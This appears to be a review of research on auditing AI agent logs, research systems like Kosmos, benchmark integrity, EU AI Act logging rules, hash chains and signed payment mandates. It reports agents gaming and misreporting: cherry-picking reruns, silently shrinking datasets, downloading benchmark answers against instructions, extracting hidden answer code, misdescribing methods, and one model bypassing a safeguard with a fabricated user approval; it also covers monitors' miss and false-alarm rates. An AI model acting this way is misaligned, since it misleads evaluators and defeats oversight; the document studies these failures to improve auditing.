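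In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied researchers who return to an agent's work after a long run. They interviewed 12 people who used agents for research, and all 12 had trouble reconstructing what an agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 instead of 2,000. Another lost an entire experiment to one wrong condition in the code and noticed only because the result looked suspicious to an expert.

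Atlas, the system they built in response, arranges a run as a tree, with the user's goal at the root and branches for the directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out. Each ruled-out direction has a reason attached.

Fourteen researchers each reviewed one run with Atlas and one with a chat window and a document viewer. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 papers, hypotheses, experiments and other items. Participants rated how well they could understand the agent's decisions at a median of 6.0 out of 7 with Atlas and 3.8 without it. The plain log contained the same rejected and postponed directions, but people struggled to find them in the long text. With Atlas's tree, eight participants used these directions as a list of ideas to return to.

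No one measured whether the participants had understood the runs correctly. In the Magentic-UI study, people felt more confident with a better display but caught no more errors, so people's ratings of their own understanding are weak evidence. Several participants also found Atlas no more useful than the other display for some of the harder judgments, such as whether findings contradicted each other or addressed the goal.

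The tree depends partly on what the agent wrote down about its choices. In an example from Suh and colleagues, an agent rules out research on questions that require several steps of reasoning because the topic is "underspecified given the available literature". The user can see that the agent dropped this topic and can decide to pursue it. But the reason is the agent's own narration, and if the agent set a sample size without comment, the tree might not show that as a decision.

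A second model can also point out the decisions a user should check. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested this partly on 100 real coding conversations. For the main test, they chose conversations in which the user later objected to something the agent did. The monitoring model received only what came before the objection and had to identify the decision and the evidence for it.

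Longer histories made this harder. Averaged over three models, the monitor cited at least one of the right pieces of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of conversations and 42% of the longest third. Sun and colleagues then grouped each request with the actions and responses that followed it, using a fixed procedure that involved no model. When the monitor received the history in this form, its rate for the longest third rose to 53%.

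False alarms are a serious weakness. Given the original histories, GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alarm for 90% of the 50 conversations that needed one and 88% of the 50 that didn't, so a user would learn almost nothing from its alarms. GLM-5.3 did better with the grouped histories, raising an alarm for 54% of the conversations that needed one and 16% of those that didn't, but it still missed nearly half of the conversations that needed an alarm.

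One of five demonstrations suggests what a useful alarm would be. Codex had to choose the "best-performing" setting for a program that sorts cases into two classes. Changing the setting raised accuracy from 70% to 80% but lowered recall, the share of genuine cases that the program finds, from 100% to 33%. Without the added review, Codex chose the higher accuracy without asking the user. With the review, it asked which measure mattered more, and the user also chose accuracy. Sun and colleagues ran each demonstration once with the review and once without, and did not test whether people make better decisions with it.

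### Reading a history and changing its course

In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) report a clear gain in accuracy with VibeTrace, their system for displaying a coding agent's actions. It draws the actions as a graph, marks failed ones in red, and links each one to its full entry in the log. In preliminary interviews with 12 experienced users of coding agents, people doubted summaries written by the agent and preferred displays based on actions they could observe.

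Twenty people then answered ten multiple-choice questions about real coding histories, using VibeTrace for five questions and the ordinary text display for the other five. They got 95% right with VibeTrace and 76% with the text. They averaged 44 seconds per question with VibeTrace and 100 seconds with the text.

The questions were about what the agent had done, where an error was and what had caused it, all of which a person could answer from the history. But they would have needed the real youth price to judge the aquarium answer, and many of the histories didn't include it. A clearer layout helps people read a record correctly, but it can't add a fact that the agent never found. The team that built VibeTrace also wrote the questions, and may have favored details that its display makes prominent.

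Red marks also have limits, because they show only failed actions. One user found three in the history of a technical investigation that should have produced a web page. The first came from a temporary limit on searches, which did no harm. The other two appeared because the agent had no tool for writing files, which explained why the page was missing. But in the run where an agent logged in to a website and then logged itself out, every action succeeded, so nothing would have been red.

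VibeTrace also lets the user return to an earlier step and continue from there with new instructions. One participant asked for an app that suggests meals, and the agent picked a visual style without consulting him. He noticed the problem by looking at the finished app, then went back to the point just before the agent started building and told it to settle the design with him first. This kept their earlier discussion of the app's features, and the graph showed the original run and the new one as two branches.

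## Code and logs behind AI-written research and benchmark scores

Some AI systems carry out whole research projects and leave records too long for anyone to read in full. Kosmos, which Edison Scientific introduced in November 2025, takes a dataset and a question from a scientist and works for up to 12 hours. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. The run ends with several scientific reports, in which every statement cites either a paper or the code that produced the result.

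### Keeping the links across 200 agent runs

Kosmos works in cycles, giving up to ten tasks to two kinds of agent in each one. One analyzes the data and leaves a notebook, a file that holds code next to its output. The other searches the scientific literature. Kosmos adds a summary of each result to a shared store of findings, which Mitchener and colleagues call a world model, and uses the store to choose the next tasks. An average run includes 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches. Because the store links findings to the agent runs they came from, Kosmos can cite the right notebook in a report hours after an agent wrote that notebook.

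The links make the evidence for a claim easy to find, but checking it is still slow. A typical write-up of one discovery makes 25 claims based on eight or nine agent runs, and Mitchener and colleagues assume an expert would need two hours to do one such analysis. The links also don't always show where people helped. For a discovery about Alzheimer's disease, the notebooks don't show that the team preferred the findings from an early stage of the run, wrote new titles and summaries for them, and generated the final report from these.

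### An expert check of 102 statements

Mitchener and colleagues asked scientists to test 102 statements from three reports. The scientists marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. The paper gives only percentages, but they match these counts.

| Type of statement | Statements | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 (85.5%) |
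| Literature | 28 | 23 (82.1%) |
| Interpretation | 19 | 11 (57.9%) |
| All | 102 | 81 (79.4%) |

The scientists tested whether the statements were true without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The results therefore don't measure whether the links led to good evidence or made checking easier, and a true statement with a link to the wrong notebook would have passed.

Interpretations did worst, but there were only 19 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Interpretations are also the hardest statements to check by following links, because they combine results from the data with findings from the literature, and no single notebook or paper contains them. As with the smoothed conclusions in research reports, every source can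 be right even if the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

In one of the featured runs, for example, Kosmos analyzed chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and concluded that the cells were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It ruled out the possibility that the cells were instead making new nucleotides from raw materials, because it found no strong correlation between the raw materials and the products. Mitchener and colleagues consider that step inconclusive, because the dataset contains the level of each chemical at only one moment and the question requires measurements over time. The calculation in the notebook can still be correct, because the problem is the missing measurements.

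### Testing claims against random genes

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) independently tested three hypotheses that Kosmos had produced in radiation biology. They rebuilt each analysis and checked how often randomly chosen genes would do as well in the same data.

Kosmos had proposed that cells with more active DNA-repair genes would respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage. Across the four cell types in the data, the correlation was weak and in the wrong direction (−0.40). About 76% of random sets of five genes had a correlation at least as strong, so the data did not support the claim.

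A second hypothesis was that the activity of two genes, CDO1 and OGT, would predict how breast cancer cells respond to radiation. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70 with part of the response, and only 0.39% of random genes matched it. OGT did no better than many random genes. The third hypothesis was that a score based on 12 genes would predict the return of prostate cancer. The score ranked patients better than about 98% of random 12-gene scores, but 37% of the random scores had at least as large an effect on estimated risk.

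Nusrat and Nusrat count one supported discovery (CDO1), one uncertain result and one false result. This count is slightly too favorable because it leaves out the failure of OGT.

Even the CDO1 result is weaker than it looks, because Nusrat and Nusrat tested it on the same data in which Kosmos had found it. 0.39% of 10,000 random genes is 39 genes, so if Kosmos searched thousands of genes for a strong correlation, it would probably have found one like this by chance. The correlation is much better evidence if Kosmos picked CDO1 for biological reasons before checking the data. The notebooks could help determine which happened, because they should show how many genes Kosmos tried.

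### Choosing the result with the best test score

Machine learning researchers guard against the same problem by dividing their data. They fit a method on a training set and choose between versions with a validation set. They keep a test set for one final measurement of how the chosen version does on new cases.

Suppose an AI system tries 20 methods for predicting whether a ferry will run late, and none is better than tossing a coin. On a test set of 100 sailings, half of them late, each method will score 50% on average, give or take about 5 points, but the best of the 20 will typically score about 59%. If the system writes a paper about that method alone, the paper will report a real score for a useless method. A reader needs the log, which contains the other 19 scores, to see that the reported score was the best of 20 chance results.

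In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether two open-source AI systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose results this way. Both systems take a project from an idea to a finished paper. For each of 20 projects, the researchers picked five attempts from the log so that those with better training and validation scores also had better test scores. They then reversed the test scores, giving the best attempt the worst test score and the worst attempt the best. Each system chose an attempt ten times from the original set and ten times from the reversed one.

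| Attempt chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 picked the worst attempt almost half the time once that attempt had the best test score. A system that ignored test scores would not have changed its choices. The selection step receives the test results along with its other inputs, so the fault lies in how the developers built the system.

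Luo and colleagues looked for three other faults: choosing easy benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), letting test data leak into training, and reporting only the most flattering measure of success. They invented a task, sorting strings of colored shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems could not have learned the answers in training. The AI Scientist v2 chose 47% of its benchmarks from the easiest group when the instructions listed earlier methods' scores, and 18% when they didn't. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four benchmarks on the list, whatever they were. Neither system seemed to select measures to flatter its results, though both made choices that were hard to explain.

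To detect leaks, Luo and colleagues gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, so a method that had not seen the test labels could score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 97% or more in four of its 20 runs because it had used only part of the data or made up an easier dataset, not because it had looked at the test labels. Its papers sometimes left out the change of data.

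More recent agents make similar substitutions. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu et al., 2026) found that research agents silently shrank datasets, cut training short, or replaced a part that was supposed to learn with one that looked up the answer. Code like this can run without errors and produce a plausible score, so a log of successful commands is weak evidence that an experiment tested the claim in the paper.

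### What an LLM judge finds in the logs

Few reviewers have time to read a research project's full log, so Luo and colleagues tried having a model read it. They assembled 200 projects for each fault, half with the fault and half without. They gave an LLM judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code. The table shows the share of projects the judge flagged.

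| Fault | Paper only: faulty projects | Paper only: sound projects | With logs and code: faulty projects | With logs and code: sound projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data in training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused measures | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The judge was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with logs and code. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require both logs and code for AI-written papers.

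The judge still missed 22% of the faulty projects, including a third of those that had selected results by test score. Its false alarms would be a bigger problem in practice, where faults may be less common than in a half-faulty set. If 100 of 1,000 submitted projects had a given fault, the judge would flag about 78 of them and 270 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be right.

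The test was also easier than real reviewing in some ways. Luo and colleagues planted some of the faults themselves, particularly the data leaks, and edited the logs to match. The judge checked for a specified fault each time. It would have missed any fault that left no sign in the log or code.

Later models are better at finding planted faults, but false alarms remain common. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a test in which LLM reviewers caught nearly every flaw planted in statistical code but also flagged 17–50% of the correct scripts. In another study it cites, the best models found 46.7% of real mismatches between papers and their code. Real mismatches seem harder to find than planted flaws, although the two studies measured different things.

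### Why the layout of a log matters

Even a strong model can miss evidence that is in the log. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) had three systems, including Kosmos, develop a program for classifying stars whose brightness varies. The researchers took 50 claims from each system's results and altered 25 to make the work look better. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then looked for the altered claims, with access to the research records.

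They measured the auditor's performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of altered claims it caught with the share of its flags that were correct. A perfect score is 1. The auditor scored 0.965 on the records of DiscoveryAgent, the team's own system, and lower on the other systems' records. When it had only the reports and no records, it scored between 0.135 and 0.315.

The errors it missed show that a complete record can still be hard to use. One altered claim about Kosmos's work gave the share of stars with a certain measurement as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught this, because the summary of the data pointed to another file for the true figure. In the record of a general coding agent, a report had originally warned that the agent used the same data to choose a method and to score it, the same kind of selection as in the ferry example. After the researchers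 removed the warning, all three audits missed the change, although the record still contained the evidence, spread across separate experiments.

DiscoveryAgent stores each request with its results and the version of the code at that point, which probably explains much of its advantage. But its developers also designed the test. Altering a report after the fact also creates a mismatch with the record, whereas a mistake that the system made in its analysis and reported faithfully would not. Queen and colleagues therefore describe the test as a measure of finding errors in records, not of scientific correctness.

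They also tested whether an auditor helps human reviewers. Eight reviewers had an hour to find errors planted in an AI-written paper about predicting the effects of mutations in proteins. Four had only the paper and code, while the other four also had the full research record and an AI auditor that could answer questions about it. The first group found one planted error in total, and the second group averaged 3.5 per reviewer. A gap that large is encouraging even with so few reviewers, but it could be due to the auditor, the extra records or both. The reviewers also corrected the auditor. When one pointed to a figure that contradicted its claim of an error, the auditor withdrew the claim.

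### Papers that do not match their code

A simpler check is to run the code again. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 papers, 15 by each of five AI research systems, on problems such as routing data cheaply between cloud services. For the 12 papers per system whose scores should not depend on the computer used, they ran the submitted code and compared the result with the reported score.

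Only five of the 12 scores reported by The AI Scientist v2 matched the scores from its code. In four of the seven mismatches, the model writing the paper had taken a score from a different version of the program. For instance, one paper reported 25.39, a score from a side experiment, but its code scored 22.79. This resembles the selection that Luo and colleagues found in the same system, but one of the four papers reported a score that was too low, so some of the mismatches may have been accidental.

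Meng and colleagues also had a group of LLM judges compare each paper's description of its method with the code. For a system called AutoResearchClaw, the two matched in only three of 15 papers. The agent that wrote the papers could not see the code's logic, so it made up descriptions from other information. These judgments are less reliable than rerunning code. In a related check for rule-breaking, only two of five judges objected to a program that raised its score by scrambling the columns of a table, so the program passed.

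ScientistOne, the team's own system, is designed to prevent such errors as it writes. Each sentence with a number gets a tag that points to a line in the experiment log, and software checks that the number matches the log to within 5%. Of 639 numerical claims, 627 passed, and most of the other 12 were false alarms. The system then removes the tags from the finished paper, so readers need the working files to use them.

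The tags do little to help verify claims without numbers. In one ScientistOne paper, the writing model described the method as guided by a language model, although the code was a fixed routine that never called one. An automated reviewer also rejected some papers for exaggerations such as "near-optimal". *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) reports a similar limit for another system that links claims to evidence. That system's records were more often sufficient to verify claims, but researchers still had to check separately which part of a method was responsible for a result and whether the result would hold on other benchmarks.

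### Write-ups that leave out the reruns

Models released in 2026 still select favorable results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips to invent a better way of training a language model. Epoch AI compared the models' methods with one from a recent paper that neither had seen.

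GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the published method's gain, adjusted for how slowly Sol's method ran, and Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both write-ups implied better results than these. When the models got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely, as with the 20 ferry methods. Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measures.

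The transcripts contained both the repeated runs and the models' reasoning about them. Fable 5 wrote that it was rerunning "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. The agent's own account is more credible here than one that excuses a result, because it fits the logged actions and counts against the agent. Owen and Bye still consider it unclear whether the models were cheating deliberately, confused, or behaving incoherently.

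The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, SDPO, which it had probably learned about in training. Its write-up did not name SDPO, but the transcript shows the model searching for "SDPO" in the code it had been given, which is good evidence that it knew the method.

Most of these statements described work that the models had done, unlike the coding agents' false test reports. They misled readers mainly by omission, so checking whether each sentence was true would not have been enough. Someone had to check the full transcript for what the write-up left out.

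### Right answers reached by a wrong route

Benchmarks for agents usually record only whether the final answer was right. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) collected the logs of 21,730 agent runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks in areas such as web browsing, coding and customer service. The logs were too long for people to read, so the researchers used Docent, a tool in which language models search transcripts for particular behaviors.

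The AssistantBench benchmark contains questions that an agent should answer by searching several websites. In eight cases, an agent instead found the benchmark's answers, either in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face or in a research paper. On two scientific coding benchmarks, agents sometimes wrote a plausible answer directly into the program so that it would pass the tests. The score alone does not show whether the agent did the work.

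CAISI, the US government's center for evaluating AI models, found similar behavior in cybersecurity tests based on past competitions. Agents looked for published solutions online, and in one case found an answer that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file. Queen and colleagues excluded Kosmos, a research system, from their protein comparison because it had downloaded the benchmark's answers. An auditor then found that DiscoveryAgent, another research system, had also downloaded test data in an earlier round, against its instructions. Because DiscoveryAgent had saved its state after every step, the team could go back to before the download, block access to the data and continue.

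In June 2026, the evaluation organization METR (2026) reported that its score for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. METR detected such attempts more often than for any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. Evaluators need logs to identify runs like this and decide whether to count them as successes or failures.

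A log shows how an agent reached its answer, but an evaluator also needs to know the test's rules to judge whether the method was allowed. Looking up an answer online is cheating in a test of reasoning, but it is what a user would want from a search assistant. In some of the cases that Kapoor and colleagues found, the agent was not at fault. A ready-made scaffold for an airline customer-service benchmark included examples from the benchmark itself, so any model using it had some of the answers in its instructions. The researchers discovered this from the logs after they had paid for the runs, and discarded the results.

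The logs also showed that some agents took harmful actions, such as booking flights with the wrong credit card. A benchmark that counts only right answers would give such an agent a zero, the same score as an agent that admitted it could not complete the booking.

Kapoor and colleagues checked a sample of the transcripts that Docent had flagged to see how many it had flagged correctly. This check doesn't show how many cases Docent missed, so the eight lookups may be an undercount.

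### An airline test with broken tasks

Scores can also be too low. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reread logs from τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 customer-service tasks. The agent talks to a customer played by another model, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and must follow the airline's written policy.

The usual score, written pass^5, estimates how often an agent would succeed at a task five times in a row. If the agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts, the estimate for that task is C(*c*, 5) / C(*n*, 5), where C(*n*, 5) is the number of ways to choose five attempts out of *n*. The final score is the average over all tasks. An agent that gets every task right 90% of the time would score only about 59%, because 0.9^5 ≈ 0.59.

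Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that almost every agent failed, or that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones, because either pattern suggests a problem with the task. They gave LLM judges the instructions, the log, the agent's answer and the official answer, but not the benchmark's grade, and asked whether the agent deserved to pass. The researchers then checked each task by hand.

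They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and another eight had errors in the database or grading. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The increase comes almost entirely from removing tasks that nobody passed. A score of 20.8% on 50 tasks is 10.4 tasks passed, and 40.0% on 25 tasks is 10, so the 25 flawed tasks contributed only 0.4. Removing 25 hard but fair tasks would have raised the average in the same way, so the conclusion depends on whether the removed tasks were really broken. The evidence that they were is fairly good, since people checked each one and another team had separately found many of the same problems. But a search that starts from failures is unlikely to find tasks that let wrong answers pass, so the new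 score could be too high.

The same logs showed differences that the score did not reflect. In 13 of the sound tasks, the customer pushes for something that the policy forbids, such as an undeserved refund. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. An airline choosing between them would want to know that, because real customers would soon discover whether they could persuade its agent to break the policy.

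### The case for reading logs

Kirgis and colleagues argue that anyone who relies on a benchmark score assumes that the score reflects ability, that the ability will carry over to real work, and that the agent will work safely. Published answers and broken tasks undermine the first assumption, and the agent that gives in to pushy customers undermines the other two. A score can't reveal these problems, so the researchers consider log analysis necessary, though not sufficient, for a credible evaluation.

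Kirgis and colleagues agree that a perfect benchmark would need less scrutiny, but they argue that building better benchmarks isn't enough because nobody can predict every shortcut an agent will find. The airline benchmark supports their argument, since it was already in wide use when they found errors in half its tasks. Evaluators can fix such errors once they know about them, and logs are one of the best ways to find them.

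A benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will perform elsewhere, and an agent that downloads the answers will fail when there are none to download. The objection that only results matter, and that finding an unexpected shortcut therefore shows real ability, is weak for leaked answers. It is stronger for shortcuts that would also work on the job, which an evaluator might reasonably count as successes.

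The most practical objection is that reading millions of words of logs requires LLM judges, which make mistakes and cost money. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behavior in a transcript is much easier than carrying out a long task, and that reading a few logs closely can be more informative than paying for more runs. The audits of research systems only partly support this. Logs made the judges far better at finding faults, but Luo and colleagues' judge still flagged 30% of sound projects. Kirgis and colleagues want evaluators to define exactly what they are looking for and to compare the judge's labels with human labels on transcripts not used to write the definitions.

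The amount of checking needed depends on the purpose. Someone looking for a rare disaster, such as an agent deleting a database, can tolerate many false alarms because a person can review each one. Someone estimating how often agents cheat needs to know how many cases the judge misses and how many it wrongly flags, since either error changes the estimate.

Kirgis and colleagues also write that only logs reveal "how and why" an agent succeeded. The claim is well supported for "how", but the "why" often depends on the model's own account of its reasons. Evaluators can establish from logs that an agent downloaded the answers or repeated a run until the score improved, and they can correct the score without knowing why the agent did it.

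Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, but often not the logs that outsiders need to check those scores. Kirgis and colleagues want developers to release the logs by default, with personal information removed. Where publication could reveal trade secrets or let later models learn the answers, they propose giving access only to independent evaluators.

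## Who keeps the log and whether it can be altered

The company that runs an AI system also tends to keep its logs, so evaluators who want a benchmark's logs usually have to ask the developer. That company decides what to record, how long to keep it and who can read it, and it may be able to change an entry. It may also have something to lose if the log reveals a mistake. The European Union's AI Act removes some of these decisions from the company's control, and cryptography can reveal later changes to a log.

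### Logging under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets its most detailed rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as ranking job applicants or identifying people by their faces. Others are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. If a ferry operator buys software to rank applicants for deckhand jobs, the software company is the provider and the ferry operator is the deployer.

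*Article 12*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications, to monitor the system after its sale, and to monitor it in use. The article doesn't mention tool calls or screenshots. It lists minimum log contents for only one type of system, remote biometric identification, which includes software that matches faces in a crowd against a database. That log must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The company that sells the applicant-ranking software has to work out which events are relevant.

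*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors don't satisfy the article when people and AI systems work together. Many serious failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody exercised. If the ferry's hiring manager is supposed to review every rejection but approves 200 in a minute, a log of the software's scores would still look normal. It is debatable whether the law requires more, since Article 12 requires only traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". Even the list of what biometric systems must log includes the names of the human reviewers but not how they reached their decision.

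Providers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to *Article 19* on activeMind.legal's site. Deployers have the same duty, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. A rejected applicant who learns after eight months that the software misread sailing certificates might find that the provider and the deployer have both lawfully deleted the log.

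Both duties cover only logs the company controls. If the ranking software runs on the provider's servers, the ferry operator may have no log to keep. If the software uses another company's tool, that company may hold part of the record, as when Anthropic's servers run a web search. The Act mostly leaves this problem to contracts. Under the current text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a provider and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers that offer their tools to the public under a free, open-source license are exempt.

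None of these logging duties applies yet. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, as the law firm White & Case notes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. The regulation cites delays in writing technical standards and setting up national oversight as reasons for the changes.

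Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The ferry operator could therefore buy ranking software released in mid-2027 and use it for years without the Act requiring a log.

### Who may read the logs

Providers and deployers routinely read these logs. A national authority can also get access to a provider's logs if it gives reasons for its request, under *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*, on ai-act-law.eu, but it must keep what it learns confidential. Deployers have a general duty to cooperate with authorities.

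The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises some systems itself, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms or search engines. The European Union's 2026 regulation lets the Office inspect a company's premises, copy its records and order it to retain data, though such an order is useful only if it arrives before the company deletes the log.

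Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as anti-discrimination agencies, can request documentation kept under the Act. They go through the national market surveillance authority, which must get the material from the company if necessary. The wording seems broad enough to include logs.

The articles on logging don't entitle an applicant or a worker to see the log. A deployer must tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make or assist a decision about them, and employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. Applicants and workers can complain to an authority, which may then examine the log. Separately, data protection law lets people request the personal data that a company holds about them, which might include some log entries.

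An authority usually asks for a log after something has gone wrong, by which time the company knows which entries matter. Article 12 has no rule against altering logs. The AI Office can fine a company that gives it incorrect or incomplete information, which discourages tampering but doesn't help anyone detect it.

### How a hash chain reveals a change

A hash function calculates a fixed-length fingerprint from a text of any length. The same text always produces the same fingerprint. With a good function, such as the widely used SHA-256, changing even one letter produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one.

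In a hash chain, software computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

Here *e*ₙ is the text of entry *n*, *h*ₙ is its fingerprint and H is the hash function. Each fingerprint therefore depends on every earlier entry.

A toy version can be checked by hand. Suppose an AI agent issues refunds for the Port Ellery ferry and logs each one. Each entry's fingerprint is the last two digits of (7 × previous fingerprint + refund in dollars). The first entry uses 0 as the previous fingerprint. Later, someone changes the second refund from $40 to $4 to hide an overpayment.

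| Entry | Original refund | Original fingerprint | Altered refund | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 → **12** | $12 | **12** |
| 2 | $40 | 7 × 12 + 40 = 124 → **24** | $4 | 7 × 12 + 4 = 88 → **88** |
| 3 | $15 | 7 × 24 + 15 = 183 → **83** | $15 | 7 × 88 + 15 = 631 → **31** |

If the forger changes only the amount, anyone who recalculates entry 2 will get 88 where the log has 24. Replacing the 24 with 88 fixes that entry but makes the next one wrong, because its fingerprint should now be 31 instead of 83. A forger who controls the whole log can replace that number too, and the altered log will then be consistent.

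The forgery fails if someone outside the company already has the original final fingerprint, 83. An auditor or a regulator could hold it, or the company could publish it. One short number protects the whole log up to that point, and the person who holds it doesn't need to see any of the entries.

The toy function is too weak for real use. Changing the second refund to $140 would leave the fingerprint at 24, because only the last two digits count. A real system would put the entire entry, including the time, tool, inputs and result, through a function like SHA-256.

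### What the chain leaves open

If a company sends an outsider a fingerprint of its log, a later match proves that nobody has changed the log since the outsider received the fingerprint. A company that sends one every midnight can still rewrite the day's entries before then.

The chain also can't prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the agent refunded $40 and the software recorded $4, the chain will preserve the wrong figure. In an August 2026 investigation for METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reported that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, some logged tool calls did not match what was run. Hashing those transcripts would have preserved the mismatches.

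A hash chain also can't reveal actions that were never recorded. If the agent issues a fourth refund through a route that the recorder doesn't cover, the software computes the next fingerprint from the last entry it has, and the chain looks unbroken. This matters when a missing entry is the evidence, as when someone rejects an agent's claim that it ran the tests because the log contains no test command. A hash chain can rule out later deletion of the command, but the reader needs another reason to believe that the recorder would have captured it.

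A record kept by someone else can be used to check the log. If a ferry operator's AI agent logs three refunds but the operator's bank lists four, the log is probably incomplete. The bank's list is useful because the operator didn't write it.

### Signed mandates for shopping agents

Online purchases already involve several parties, and each can use a digital signature to vouch for its part of the record. A signer uses a secret key to compute a signature from a text, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If someone changes the text, the check fails. Only the holder of the secret key can produce the signature, whereas anyone can calculate a hash. A company therefore can't rewrite a statement that its customer signed, though it can rewrite its own statements and sign them again.

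Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as an open standard for purchases by AI agents. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body, is now developing it, according to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. The protocol is still closer to a proposal than to an established system. *AP2*, a guide by the software company Lumar, described adoption as "early pilots" in July 2026.

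The designers treat the shopping agent as a potential attacker, because a language model handles its communication. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes the following steps for a purchase that the user approves in person:

1. The agent assembles an order with a merchant. The merchant signs the checkout, which contains the goods and the price.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a confirmation screen, shows the order to the user. Ordinary software must run this screen, with no language model involved.
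3. The user's approval produces two signed documents. The Checkout Mandate authorizes the purchase and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate authorizes the payment and goes to the companies that handle it. Each contains a fingerprint of the merchant's signed checkout, so nobody can attach it to a different order.
4. The merchant and its payment processor return receipts, which contain fingerprints of the mandates they accepted or rejected.

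A user can also authorize a purchase in advance, for example by telling the agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. In that case the user signs "open" mandates, which contain the conditions and the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs the final mandates with its own key. The merchant must check that the order meets the conditions before completing the sale.

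Suppose the agent pays $120 for the shoes. The open mandate contains the $100 limit and the merchant's signed checkout contains the price, so together they show that the purchase exceeded what the user authorized and that the merchant should have refused it. If the price was $95, the same documents are good evidence against a user who denies agreeing to the purchase. They can settle a dispute over whether the user authorized this order on these terms.

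Signatures would also have helped in some earlier cases. When Claude Fable 5.1 bypassed a safeguard by quoting an approval the user had never written, a system that required the user's signature could have rejected the request. A Payment Mandate can also restrict which card an agent uses, which would address the hypothetical case of an agent charging a flight to a traveler's personal card.

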